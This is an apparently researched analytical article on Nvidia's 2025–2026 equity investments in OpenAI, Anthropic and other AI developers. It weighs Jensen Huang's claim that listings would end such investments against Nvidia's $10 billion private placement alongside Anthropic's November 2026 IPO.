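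Investors can also buy shares in an IPO or afterwards, as Nvidia had done with CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips. Like the labs, CoreWeave was a fast-growing user of those chips. Nvidia owned part of CoreWeave before its IPO in March 2025, bought more shares in the offering, and invested another $2 billion in January 2026.

Nvidia had even negotiated its own price with a listed company, Intel, which agreed in September 2025 to sell it $5 billion of new shares at $23.28 each. By the time Nvidia completed the purchase in December, Intel's shares were trading more than 50 percent higher. In the week of Huang's talk, Nvidia also put $4 billion into Lumentum and Coherent, two listed makers of optical components, according to *NVIDIA Live Thursday Updates* (Bleeker, 2026).

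### What a listing does change

A more generous reading is that Huang was talking about large, privately negotiated purchases. Temple wrote that after an IPO, Nvidia could still buy shares on the open market but could no longer negotiate a private deal that strengthened its relationship with the company.

When Nvidia buys shares on an exchange, it pays the shareholder who is selling them, not the company. If it bought $30 billion of OpenAI's stock that way, OpenAI would have no more money for computing and no reason to promise anything in return. To fund OpenAI, Nvidia would have to persuade it to issue new shares. A listed company has less need to issue shares to a single investor, because it can sell them to the public at a price everyone can see.

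The $30 billion OpenAI investment was also much larger than these deals with listed companies. The largest of them, the $5 billion purchase of Intel shares, was a sixth of the size. Huang had good reason to think that Nvidia would rarely, if ever, buy $30 billion of shares from a public company.

The expected listing also made the original $100 billion plan awkward. If OpenAI had listed by the end of 2026, Nvidia would have made most of its staged payments to a public company, at the market price at the time. This would still have been possible, since AMD, a listed company, had promised OpenAI shares in AMD in stages.

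But the listing cannot be the whole reason for dropping the $100 billion plan, since the companies had reportedly abandoned it before Huang's talk. On 1 February he told reporters that Nvidia would consider OpenAI's funding rounds "one at a time", Bloomberg reported, which suggests he expected more than one. A month later he said the current round might be the last.

### Criticism of circular financing

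Bleeker thought Nvidia "likely wants to tamp down on" accusations that it was funding its own sales. Notebookcheck also saw a possible shift away from Nvidia's role as a key financier of AI. In the week of the September 2025 announcement, Fortune (2025) had already reported that the OpenAI deal had added to investors' unease about an AI bubble. According to Bleeker, the concern had weighed on Nvidia's shares, and skeptics compared its deals with those of Nortel, a telecom equipment maker that, like Lucent, had financed its customers.

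This explanation covers both labs. It would also explain why Huang volunteered the point to investors. It is also consistent with Nvidia's investments in Lumentum and Coherent, which supply Nvidia rather than buy its chips. Bleeker expected more deals of that kind and fewer "massive checks" for AI developers.

Nvidia's actions in August are hard to reconcile with the idea that criticism of its deals led to the statement. The company guaranteed OpenAI's leases in Ohio and said it would support the credit of another, unnamed lab for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing. "We know some will call this circular financing," Kress told analysts that month, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), before defending the deals. Criticism may have influenced how Huang presented the investments in March, but it did not stop Nvidia from taking on larger commitments five months later.

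### Doubts about OpenAI

Another possible explanation is that Huang had become less enthusiastic about OpenAI. The main evidence is the Wall Street Journal's January report of his private criticism. Babu also cited a Financial Times report that Nvidia and OpenAI had dropped the $100 billion deal amid doubts about the health of the AI sector.

In public, however, Huang expressed confidence in OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that he told reporters in Taipei, "I believe in OpenAI," and called it "one of the most consequential companies of our time". A supplier is unlikely to say otherwise about a major customer. Nvidia's $30 billion investment is better evidence of confidence, because the company agreed to it after the Journal's story, at a valuation 46 percent higher than the one in the letter of intent.

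Doubts about OpenAI could help explain why Nvidia invested $30 billion in it instead of $100 billion, but not why Huang also expected to stop investing in Anthropic, whose competition with OpenAI reportedly worried him.

### OpenAI's other chip suppliers

PC Gamer described tension between Nvidia and OpenAI, which was reportedly unhappy with Nvidia's GPUs. OpenAI had signed its deal for AMD's chips in October 2025, and other large buyers were also spreading their orders among suppliers. A week before Huang's talk, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had agreed to buy billions of dollars of AMD's chips, days after committing to millions of Nvidia's. On the day of the talk, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said his company expected to deliver 3 gigawatts of chips for Anthropic in 2027.

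Seaport analyst Jay Goldberg has argued that AMD is catching up and that Google's TPU may be the better chip for large AI workloads. "The competition is real and getting better," he said, according to Stocktwits.

Competition from other chipmakers could lead Nvidia to invest more in its customers, to keep their business. It might well also make Nvidia reluctant to fund a customer that could spend the money on a competitor's chips, but Nvidia's record fits the first possibility better. It pledged $10 billion to Anthropic six weeks after OpenAI's deal with AMD, although Anthropic already relied on chips from Amazon and Google. It then agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI.

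In August, Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked Huang how he justified investing in labs that were designing their own chips. Arya mentioned Jalapeño, an OpenAI chip that the company had compared favorably with Nvidia's Blackwell. Huang replied that many such chips only run trained models for one cloud or service, while Nvidia's systems handle every stage of AI work in any cloud. He said he had "100% confidence" that the labs would keep using Nvidia's systems.

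OpenAI remained an Nvidia customer. Kress said its existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. She put Nvidia's potential revenue at $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, so the 12 gigawatts would be worth between $300 billion and $480 billion, depending on the mix of the two.

### Friction with Anthropic

Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic wants strict American limits on the sale of these chips, and in January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling them to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang has argued that China has plenty of computing power anyway. In an April interview quoted by Wccftech, he called the idea that China would not be able to have AI chips "completely nonsense".

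Anthropic was also in a contract dispute with the Pentagon when Huang spoke. Nvidia needs US government licenses to sell its restricted chips in China, so it had a reason not to appear too close to a company at odds with the administration. This is only a possible motive, as Huang has not connected the dispute with the investment in any published remarks.

Two weeks after his talk, Huang answered a question about how Anthropic could have handled the Pentagon negotiations better. He praised the desire to warn people about AI, then added, "Warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). The criticism was milder than one would expect from an investor breaking with the company.

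The disagreement over China is also older than the investment. Nvidia and Anthropic argued publicly about export controls in May 2025, six months before Nvidia pledged the $10 billion. The Pentagon dispute was more recent, so its timing fits better, but Nvidia's business with Anthropic kept growing. In May 2026 Huang named more sales to leading AI developers as one thing that could lift sales of Blackwell and Vera Rubin above the $1 trillion Nvidia already expected. Sherwood News took this to mean Anthropic in particular. Friction with Anthropic also could not explain what he said about OpenAI.

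### Selling chips without buying shares

PC Gamer offered a simpler explanation, that Nvidia had no need to invest more. It based this partly on Huang's remark that revenues would follow if OpenAI got enough computing capacity. Huang was probably talking about OpenAI's revenues, but the explanation still holds, because a lab that earns enough from its computing power can buy more without selling shares to its supplier.

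Bleeker noted that the labs also had plenty of capital available from other investors, who had wanted more shares than Anthropic was selling in its recent rounds. If a lab can raise all the money it wants, another $10 billion from Nvidia will do little to increase its chip orders.

By August, however, Kress was saying that the labs were growing "faster than what their balance sheets and credit profiles can support". She expected labs that Nvidia supports with its own balance sheet to account for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year. A share that large casts doubt on the idea that Nvidia no longer needed to help its customers pay.

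The labs' main problem was credit, though, and a guarantee from Nvidia does more to secure a 20-year lease than a one-time share purchase does. Nvidia had also arranged for six investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and KKR, to set up financing platforms meant to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, about ten times the nearly $50 billion Nvidia itself had invested in the labs. Nvidia still had to help some labs pay for computing, but no longer had to do so mainly by buying their shares.

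This explanation applies to both labs and fits what Nvidia did next. It is also consistent with Huang's own reason, because a listing gives a lab another large source of money besides Nvidia.

### How Nvidia's shares moved

Bloomberg reported Huang's remarks at 2:57 p.m. New York time on 4 March, about an hour before the stock market closed, so investors could trade on the news that afternoon, although Bleeker, who followed the shares the next day, wrote that Huang had spoken "last night". The prices for 4 and 10 March come from TIKR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Signals End Of Massive OpenAI Investments* and Yahoo Finance's *Stock Market Today, March 10* (2026), and the moves on 5 March come from Bleeker.

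| Time in New York | Nvidia's shares | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | About $183 | Huang's talk |
| 5 March, 8:40 a.m. | Down 0.7 percent before the market opened | Broadcom up 5 percent after its results |
| 5 March, 10:10 a.m. | Down 0.6 percent | Software shares ahead of the market |
| 5 March, 11:30 a.m. | Slightly up | Tigress Financial Partners sets a $360 price target |
| 5 March, afternoon | Down 1.6 percent | Salesforce up 5 percent, Walmart down 4.3 percent |
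| 10 March, close | $184.77 | Optimism about Nvidia's business software |

None of these moves can be confidently attributed to the remark. Broadcom's strong forecast gave investors a separate reason to worry about competition for Nvidia. By the afternoon of 5 March, investors were moving money into software companies and out of much of the rest of the market. Walmart and the drugmaker Eli Lilly, which had no part in the OpenAI deal, fell more than Nvidia. Within a week, Nvidia's shares were about 1 percent above their 4 March price.

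The remark could have moved the shares in either direction. Investors worried about circular financing would have welcomed it, while those counting on the September plan for chip sales might have been disappointed. Many of them already knew that the $100 billion deal would not happen.

Analysts do not seem to have changed their valuations because of Huang's statement. Ivan Feinseth of Tigress based his $360 target on the more than $650 billion that the largest cloud companies were due to spend in 2026, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Signals Pause on Startup Stakes*. Deutsche Bank raised its target to only $220, but it did so on 26 February, before the talk.

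### Huang's regret in August

Answering Arya on 26 August, Huang called investing in the labs a "once-in-a-generation opportunity". He said his only regret was "that I didn't invest more and sooner". He added that two of the companies would probably go public soon, and that they and the other labs would be among "the most consequential technology companies in history".

Taken at face value, the remark supports Huang's own account. If he wished Nvidia had bought more, then in March he meant that the chance to invest was about to end, not that he no longer wanted it. That counts against the idea that he had lost faith in OpenAI or wanted distance from Anthropic.

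It is weak evidence, however. Anthropic's valuation had more than doubled since February, so almost any early investor would have wished for more shares. Huang was also answering a skeptical question about whether Nvidia was funding its future competitors, which gave him reason to sound enthusiastic. And he had said much the same about another lab, Elon Musk's xAI, telling CNBC that his "only regret" was not giving Musk more money, according to AI Magazine's *What is Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Biggest Business Regret?*.

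The word "sooner" may be more informative. In the April interview, Huang had already discussed missing the first OpenAI and Anthropic deals. Microsoft backed OpenAI early, and Google and Amazon backed Anthropic. The Miami Herald reported that the labs agreed in return to run their models on those investors' infrastructure. An early investment could therefore have brought Nvidia long-term business as well as shares. By March 2026 the labs had several suppliers and many willing investors, so Nvidia could no longer get those terms. Huang could regret missing them without wanting to buy more shares at the new prices.

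Arya had also asked whether Nvidia might make further equity investments. Neither Huang nor Kress answered that part, although it was a clear chance for Huang to repeat his March statement.

### Mistral and other AI developers

Nvidia kept funding other AI developers after Huang's talk. *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia, already a backer of the French company Mistral, joined a €3 billion round that Mistral closed on 8 September. The round valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. The Information's *Jensen Huang's Manic Moves* reported that Nvidia was also planning to lead a multibillion-dollar investment in Perplexity, a search company that now sells AI agents. Kress's figure of nearly $50 billion for all the labs is about $10 billion more than Huang's March figures for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so Nvidia had probably put a substantial sum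 into other labs.

These deals are evidence against the view that Nvidia wanted to stop funding companies that use its chips, and against Bleeker's prediction that it would turn to its suppliers instead. They are consistent with Huang's reason, since Mistral and Perplexity were still private. They are also much smaller. Stanciuc pointed out that Mistral's entire round was smaller than a single purchase of Anthropic shares that Nvidia was by then considering.

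Buying shares in Anthropic's IPO would be harder to reconcile with what Huang said. The listing was supposed to end Nvidia's chance to invest, but by 11 September Nvidia was in talks to invest up to $10 billion in the offering.

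## The second Anthropic investment, at its November 2026 IPO

On 20 November 2026, Nvidia completed a $10 billion purchase of new Anthropic shares, eight months after Huang had said that its first investment in the company would probably be its last. Nvidia bought the shares in a private placement alongside Anthropic's IPO, at the public price of $83 each. Two weeks later, the shares were worth about $14 billion. The purchase was the same size as Nvidia's original pledge but gave it a much smaller stake.

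### From talks to a commitment

Reuters reported on the talks in September, about two weeks after Huang told analysts that he wished Nvidia had invested more in the labs. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say* (2026), Anthropic wanted Nvidia as an anchor investor, and one source said Nvidia was considering investing up to $10 billion. An anchor investor commits to buy part of an IPO before the banks offer the shares more widely, which can reassure other investors. Nvidia had previously been an anchor investor in the IPO of the chip designer Arm.

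The sources had warned that the plans could change, and several did. The sources expected Anthropic to list before the US midterm elections at a valuation of around $2 trillion, but it listed about two weeks after them at a lower valuation. Nvidia also ended up investing alongside the public offering instead of in it.

On 10 November Anthropic disclosed that seven companies had agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares in a concurrent private placement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). Nvidia agreed to buy about $10 billion, the highest figure Reuters' source had mentioned.

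Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and Colette Kress took over as interim chief. Francine McKenna, an accountant and investigative journalist, told Garfinkle that the purchase would "likely still happen". The Seaport analyst Jay Goldberg did not expect the turmoil at Nvidia to derail the IPO.

Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said on 17 November that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, as Oreskovic reported in *Will Anthropic IPO investors get Nvidia's message* (2026). But by 4 December Huang was Nvidia's "newly reinstated CEO", according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). He, rather than a successor, is therefore likely to decide whether Nvidia buys shares in OpenAI's listing.

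### The terms of the placement

The placement depended on the IPO, so Nvidia would have bought nothing if Anthropic had called off its listing. Anthropic could still have gone public without the placement, so a failure by Nvidia to pay would not have stopped the IPO. Each of the seven companies was responsible only for its own purchase, so Google, for example, would not have had to cover Nvidia's $10 billion.

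Each buyer committed a dollar amount and agreed to pay the IPO price, whatever it turned out to be, so Nvidia got no discount. Anthropic paid its banks about 56 cents for each share in the public offering and nothing for those in the placement, as capefearadvisors found in the final prospectus. That saved Anthropic about $68 million in fees on Nvidia's purchase.

Nvidia received Class N shares, the non-voting class that Amazon and Google also hold. These shares have the same claim on Anthropic's profits and assets as the Class A shares sold to the public. Votes would have given Nvidia little influence anyway. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a company that Anthropic's founders control holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors.

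Anthropic did not register the placement shares with the SEC, so they are restricted securities, which US rules generally require buyers to hold for at least six months before selling to the public. In this case, that means until about late May 2027. The buyers did not sign a lock-up, the promise early shareholders usually make not to sell for some months. When Nvidia sells its shares to an unrelated investor, they will generally convert into voting Class A shares.

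Anthropic had obtained its existing shareholders' approval, the last potentially difficult condition in the prospectus, by the time it filed the final version. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the placement had closed. It had sold 313,253,007 Class N shares for about $26.0 billion, and it named Nvidia among the buyers.

### Seven companies in Anthropic's supply chain

All seven buyers, or their parent companies, earn money when Anthropic uses more computing power. Some sell to Anthropic directly, while others make parts for the chips it uses. The amounts and business ties below come from capefearadvisors' reading of the prospectus.

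| Buyer | Investment | Business with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | Cloud services and TPU chips |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | GPUs |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | GPUs, under a supply agreement signed in July 2026 |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | Leases equipment to Anthropic for about $125.2 billion over five years |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | One of three makers of the memory that AI chips need |
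| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | Cloud services, for at least $47.2 billion through June 2033 |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | Part of TSMC, which manufactures the chips |

AMD's investment has the most explicit link to chip sales, because its supply agreement with Anthropic also committed it to invest up to $5 billion. AMD invested half of that in the placement. Google used an option it held under an earlier financing deal.

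Capefearadvisors linked Nvidia's purchase to the November 2025 pledge but said this was its own inference. If so, Nvidia may have been paying the rest of that pledge, and Huang's March forecast would look more accurate than it does now.

However, at least part of the $10 billion November investment was new, because in February Nvidia had already paid some of the $10 billion it originally pledged. The prospectus also describes Google's and AMD's purchases as the result of earlier agreements, but capefearadvisors quotes no similar statement about Nvidia's.

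Nvidia's accounts do not show how much of the investment was new. On 17 November the company reported $20 billion of outstanding commitments to buy shares in other companies, but did not say whether the Anthropic purchase was among them.

### What $10 billion bought

A buyer that commits a fixed sum gets fewer shares as the price rises. Anthropic first expected to sell its shares for between $70 and $78. At $74, the middle of that range, Nvidia would have received:

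$10 billion ÷ $74 = 135.1 million shares

Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to set the price at $83, so Nvidia received:

$10 billion ÷ $83 = 120.5 million shares

Because the share price was $83 rather than $74, Nvidia got 14.7 million fewer shares. If it had instead agreed to buy 135.1 million shares at any price, it would have paid $11.2 billion. Amazon's notes, by contrast, convert into a fixed number of shares, so the higher price added $16.6 billion to their value.

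Nvidia's new shares were 0.91 percent of Anthropic's outstanding stock after the IPO. That figure excludes shares Anthropic may have to issue later, such as those for employees and for Amazon's notes. capefearadvisors counted 18.1 billion shares with those included, worth $1.51 trillion at the IPO price. Nvidia's purchase was 0.66 percent of that total.

The wider share count, which includes shares Anthropic may have to issue, is better for comparing the two investments because valuations in private funding rounds usually include such shares. In February, $10 billion would have bought 2.6 percent of the company. In November, it bought about a quarter of that.

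Nvidia could easily afford the investment. Its reported revenue for the quarter to 25 October averaged about $10 billion every eight days.

### Anthropic's shares after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT. They closed 17 percent above the IPO price on the first day and fell on the second, according to Associated Press' *US stocks waver as tech sell-off continues and Anthropic falls* (2026). Venema (2026), in *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink*, reported that the main US indexes were all in a correction, which usually means a drop of at least 10 percent from a recent high.

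The shares then fell below $83, giving Nvidia a paper loss within days of its purchase. They rose back above that price on 27 November, Ålandstidningen's *Uppåt på Wall Street* (2026) reported. The following Monday they gained almost 16 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). On 3 December they rose another 8.3 percent to a record close, the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 reported in *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026).

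On the morning of 4 December, Anthropic's share price reached $124.17 and then fell quickly to $114.44, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. Shares in other AI companies also fell that day, including Nvidia's, which were down 8.1 percent by mid-afternoon. A report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets had worried investors.

| Time | Share price | Value of Nvidia's 120.5 million shares |
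|---|---|---|
| IPO, 18 November | $83.00 | $10.0 billion |
| Close, 19 November | About $97 | $11.7 billion |
| Close, 3 December | About $121 | $14.6 billion |
| High, 4 December | $124.17 | $15.0 billion |
| 9:47 a.m., 4 December | $114.44 | $13.8 billion |

At the last of these prices, Nvidia had an unrealized gain of $3.8 billion, or 38 percent, in just over two weeks. It cannot yet realize that gain by selling to the public. Each $10 change in the share price raises or lowers the value of its stake by $1.2 billion, and any gain or loss up to late January will count toward Nvidia's fiscal 2027 results.

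Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December. Funds that track the index will then have to buy its shares, and *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggested that this could push the price up further. But investors know the date in advance and may already have bought shares for that reason.

### Nvidia's total holding

Nvidia also owns the shares from its first investment, but neither company has published Nvidia's total holding. Nvidia missed the 4 December deadline for its next quarterly report because of problems with its internal financial controls, according to Combs's *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (2026). The quarterly report covers the period to 25 October, before the placement closed, so it might not give the total either.

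A rough upper limit for the value of Nvidia's holding is $61 billion, at $114.44 a share. This assumes that Nvidia paid its entire first $10 billion at February's price and has sold nothing. Its 2.6 percent stake would then have shrunk to about 2.3 percent, or about 415 million shares on the wide count, as Anthropic issued shares in its May funding round, the IPO and the placement. The 120 million shares from the placement bring the total to about 535 million.

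The true figure is probably lower, because Nvidia's July accounts suggest that it paid more for some of its first shares. The only firm number is the 120.5 million shares from the placement, and Nvidia's total must be somewhat above that because it had also bought shares in February.

### Funding a customer, or buying at the market price?

Critics of circular financing can point out that every buyer on the list gains when Anthropic spends more on computing. On the day Anthropic priced its IPO, James Kisner of Water Tower Research told Osmonbekov, speaking of Nvidia's investments in general, that there were "all kinds of incentives for them to fuel the fire". He added that the stock market had rewarded Nvidia for doing so.

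The type of share also suggests that Nvidia wanted more than a financial return. It paid the full public price for nonvoting shares that it could not immediately resell. An investor interested only in profit would normally ask for a discount or buy ordinary shares in the IPO. Nvidia may have accepted worse terms because it valued its relationship with Anthropic.

Nvidia's purchase can be seen as an ordinary investment because outsiders set the price. Public investors spent $93.5 billion on shares at $83 each, more than nine times what Nvidia spent. Nvidia could not have inflated the value of its older shares by overpaying, as a supplier might when it leads a private round. Anthropic disclosed the commitments from Nvidia and the other six companies eight days before pricing the shares, which may have encouraged some public investors, but they were still free to offer less.

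Anthropic also did not need Nvidia's money to complete the sale. It increased the planned public offering from 825 million shares to 980 million because demand was high. At $83 each, the additional 155 million shares brought in $12.9 billion, more than Nvidia's whole investment. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares.

The price was also not obviously excessive relative to Anthropic's revenue. In February, investors valued the company at about 27 times its annualized revenue of $14 billion. By the end of July, annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, and at the IPO price the company was worth about 23 times that amount. Nvidia therefore paid less for each dollar of revenue than investors had in February, although it paid far more for each share. Karl Alomar, a partner at the venture firm M13, told Garfinkle that Anthropic's numbers were "fantastic".

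The purchase appears to be a fairly priced investment by a company that also had a commercial motive. It would be a weak way to create sales. At 70 cents on the dollar, at most $7 billion of the money could come back to Nvidia as revenue, about 6 percent of what it took in during a single quarter. Anthropic is also free to spend the money on other companies' chips.

Jason Schloetzer, an associate professor at Georgetown University's business school, expected "much closer scrutiny" of Anthropic's ties to Nvidia. He expected this because of the trouble at Nvidia, not the terms of the placement.

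### Did the purchase contradict Huang's words?

In March Huang said that the first $10 billion investment in Anthropic "probably will be the last as well". His forecast that Nvidia would buy no more of the company's shares was wrong, but he did not break a promise, because "probably" left room for another investment.

If Huang meant only private investments before the IPO, the purchase does not contradict him, though this is less obvious. The placement legally resembles a private round, since Nvidia bought unregistered shares directly from Anthropic under a separate agreement. But the deal depended on the IPO, closed immediately after it and used its price. Huang had been talking about what would happen once the labs went public, so the timing matters more than the legal form.

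The second investment is stronger evidence against Huang's reasoning. He had treated an IPO as the end of Nvidia's chance to make a large investment, but Anthropic's IPO gave Nvidia a chance to invest as much as it had originally pledged. A narrower version of his argument still holds, because Nvidia had to pay the public price and got a far smaller stake for its money.

Huang was still chief executive when Reuters reported the talks and when Anthropic disclosed Nvidia's commitment, so a change of leadership does not explain the difference either. He may have changed his mind as Anthropic's revenue grew, or he may not have expected Anthropic to sell shares to its suppliers alongside the IPO.
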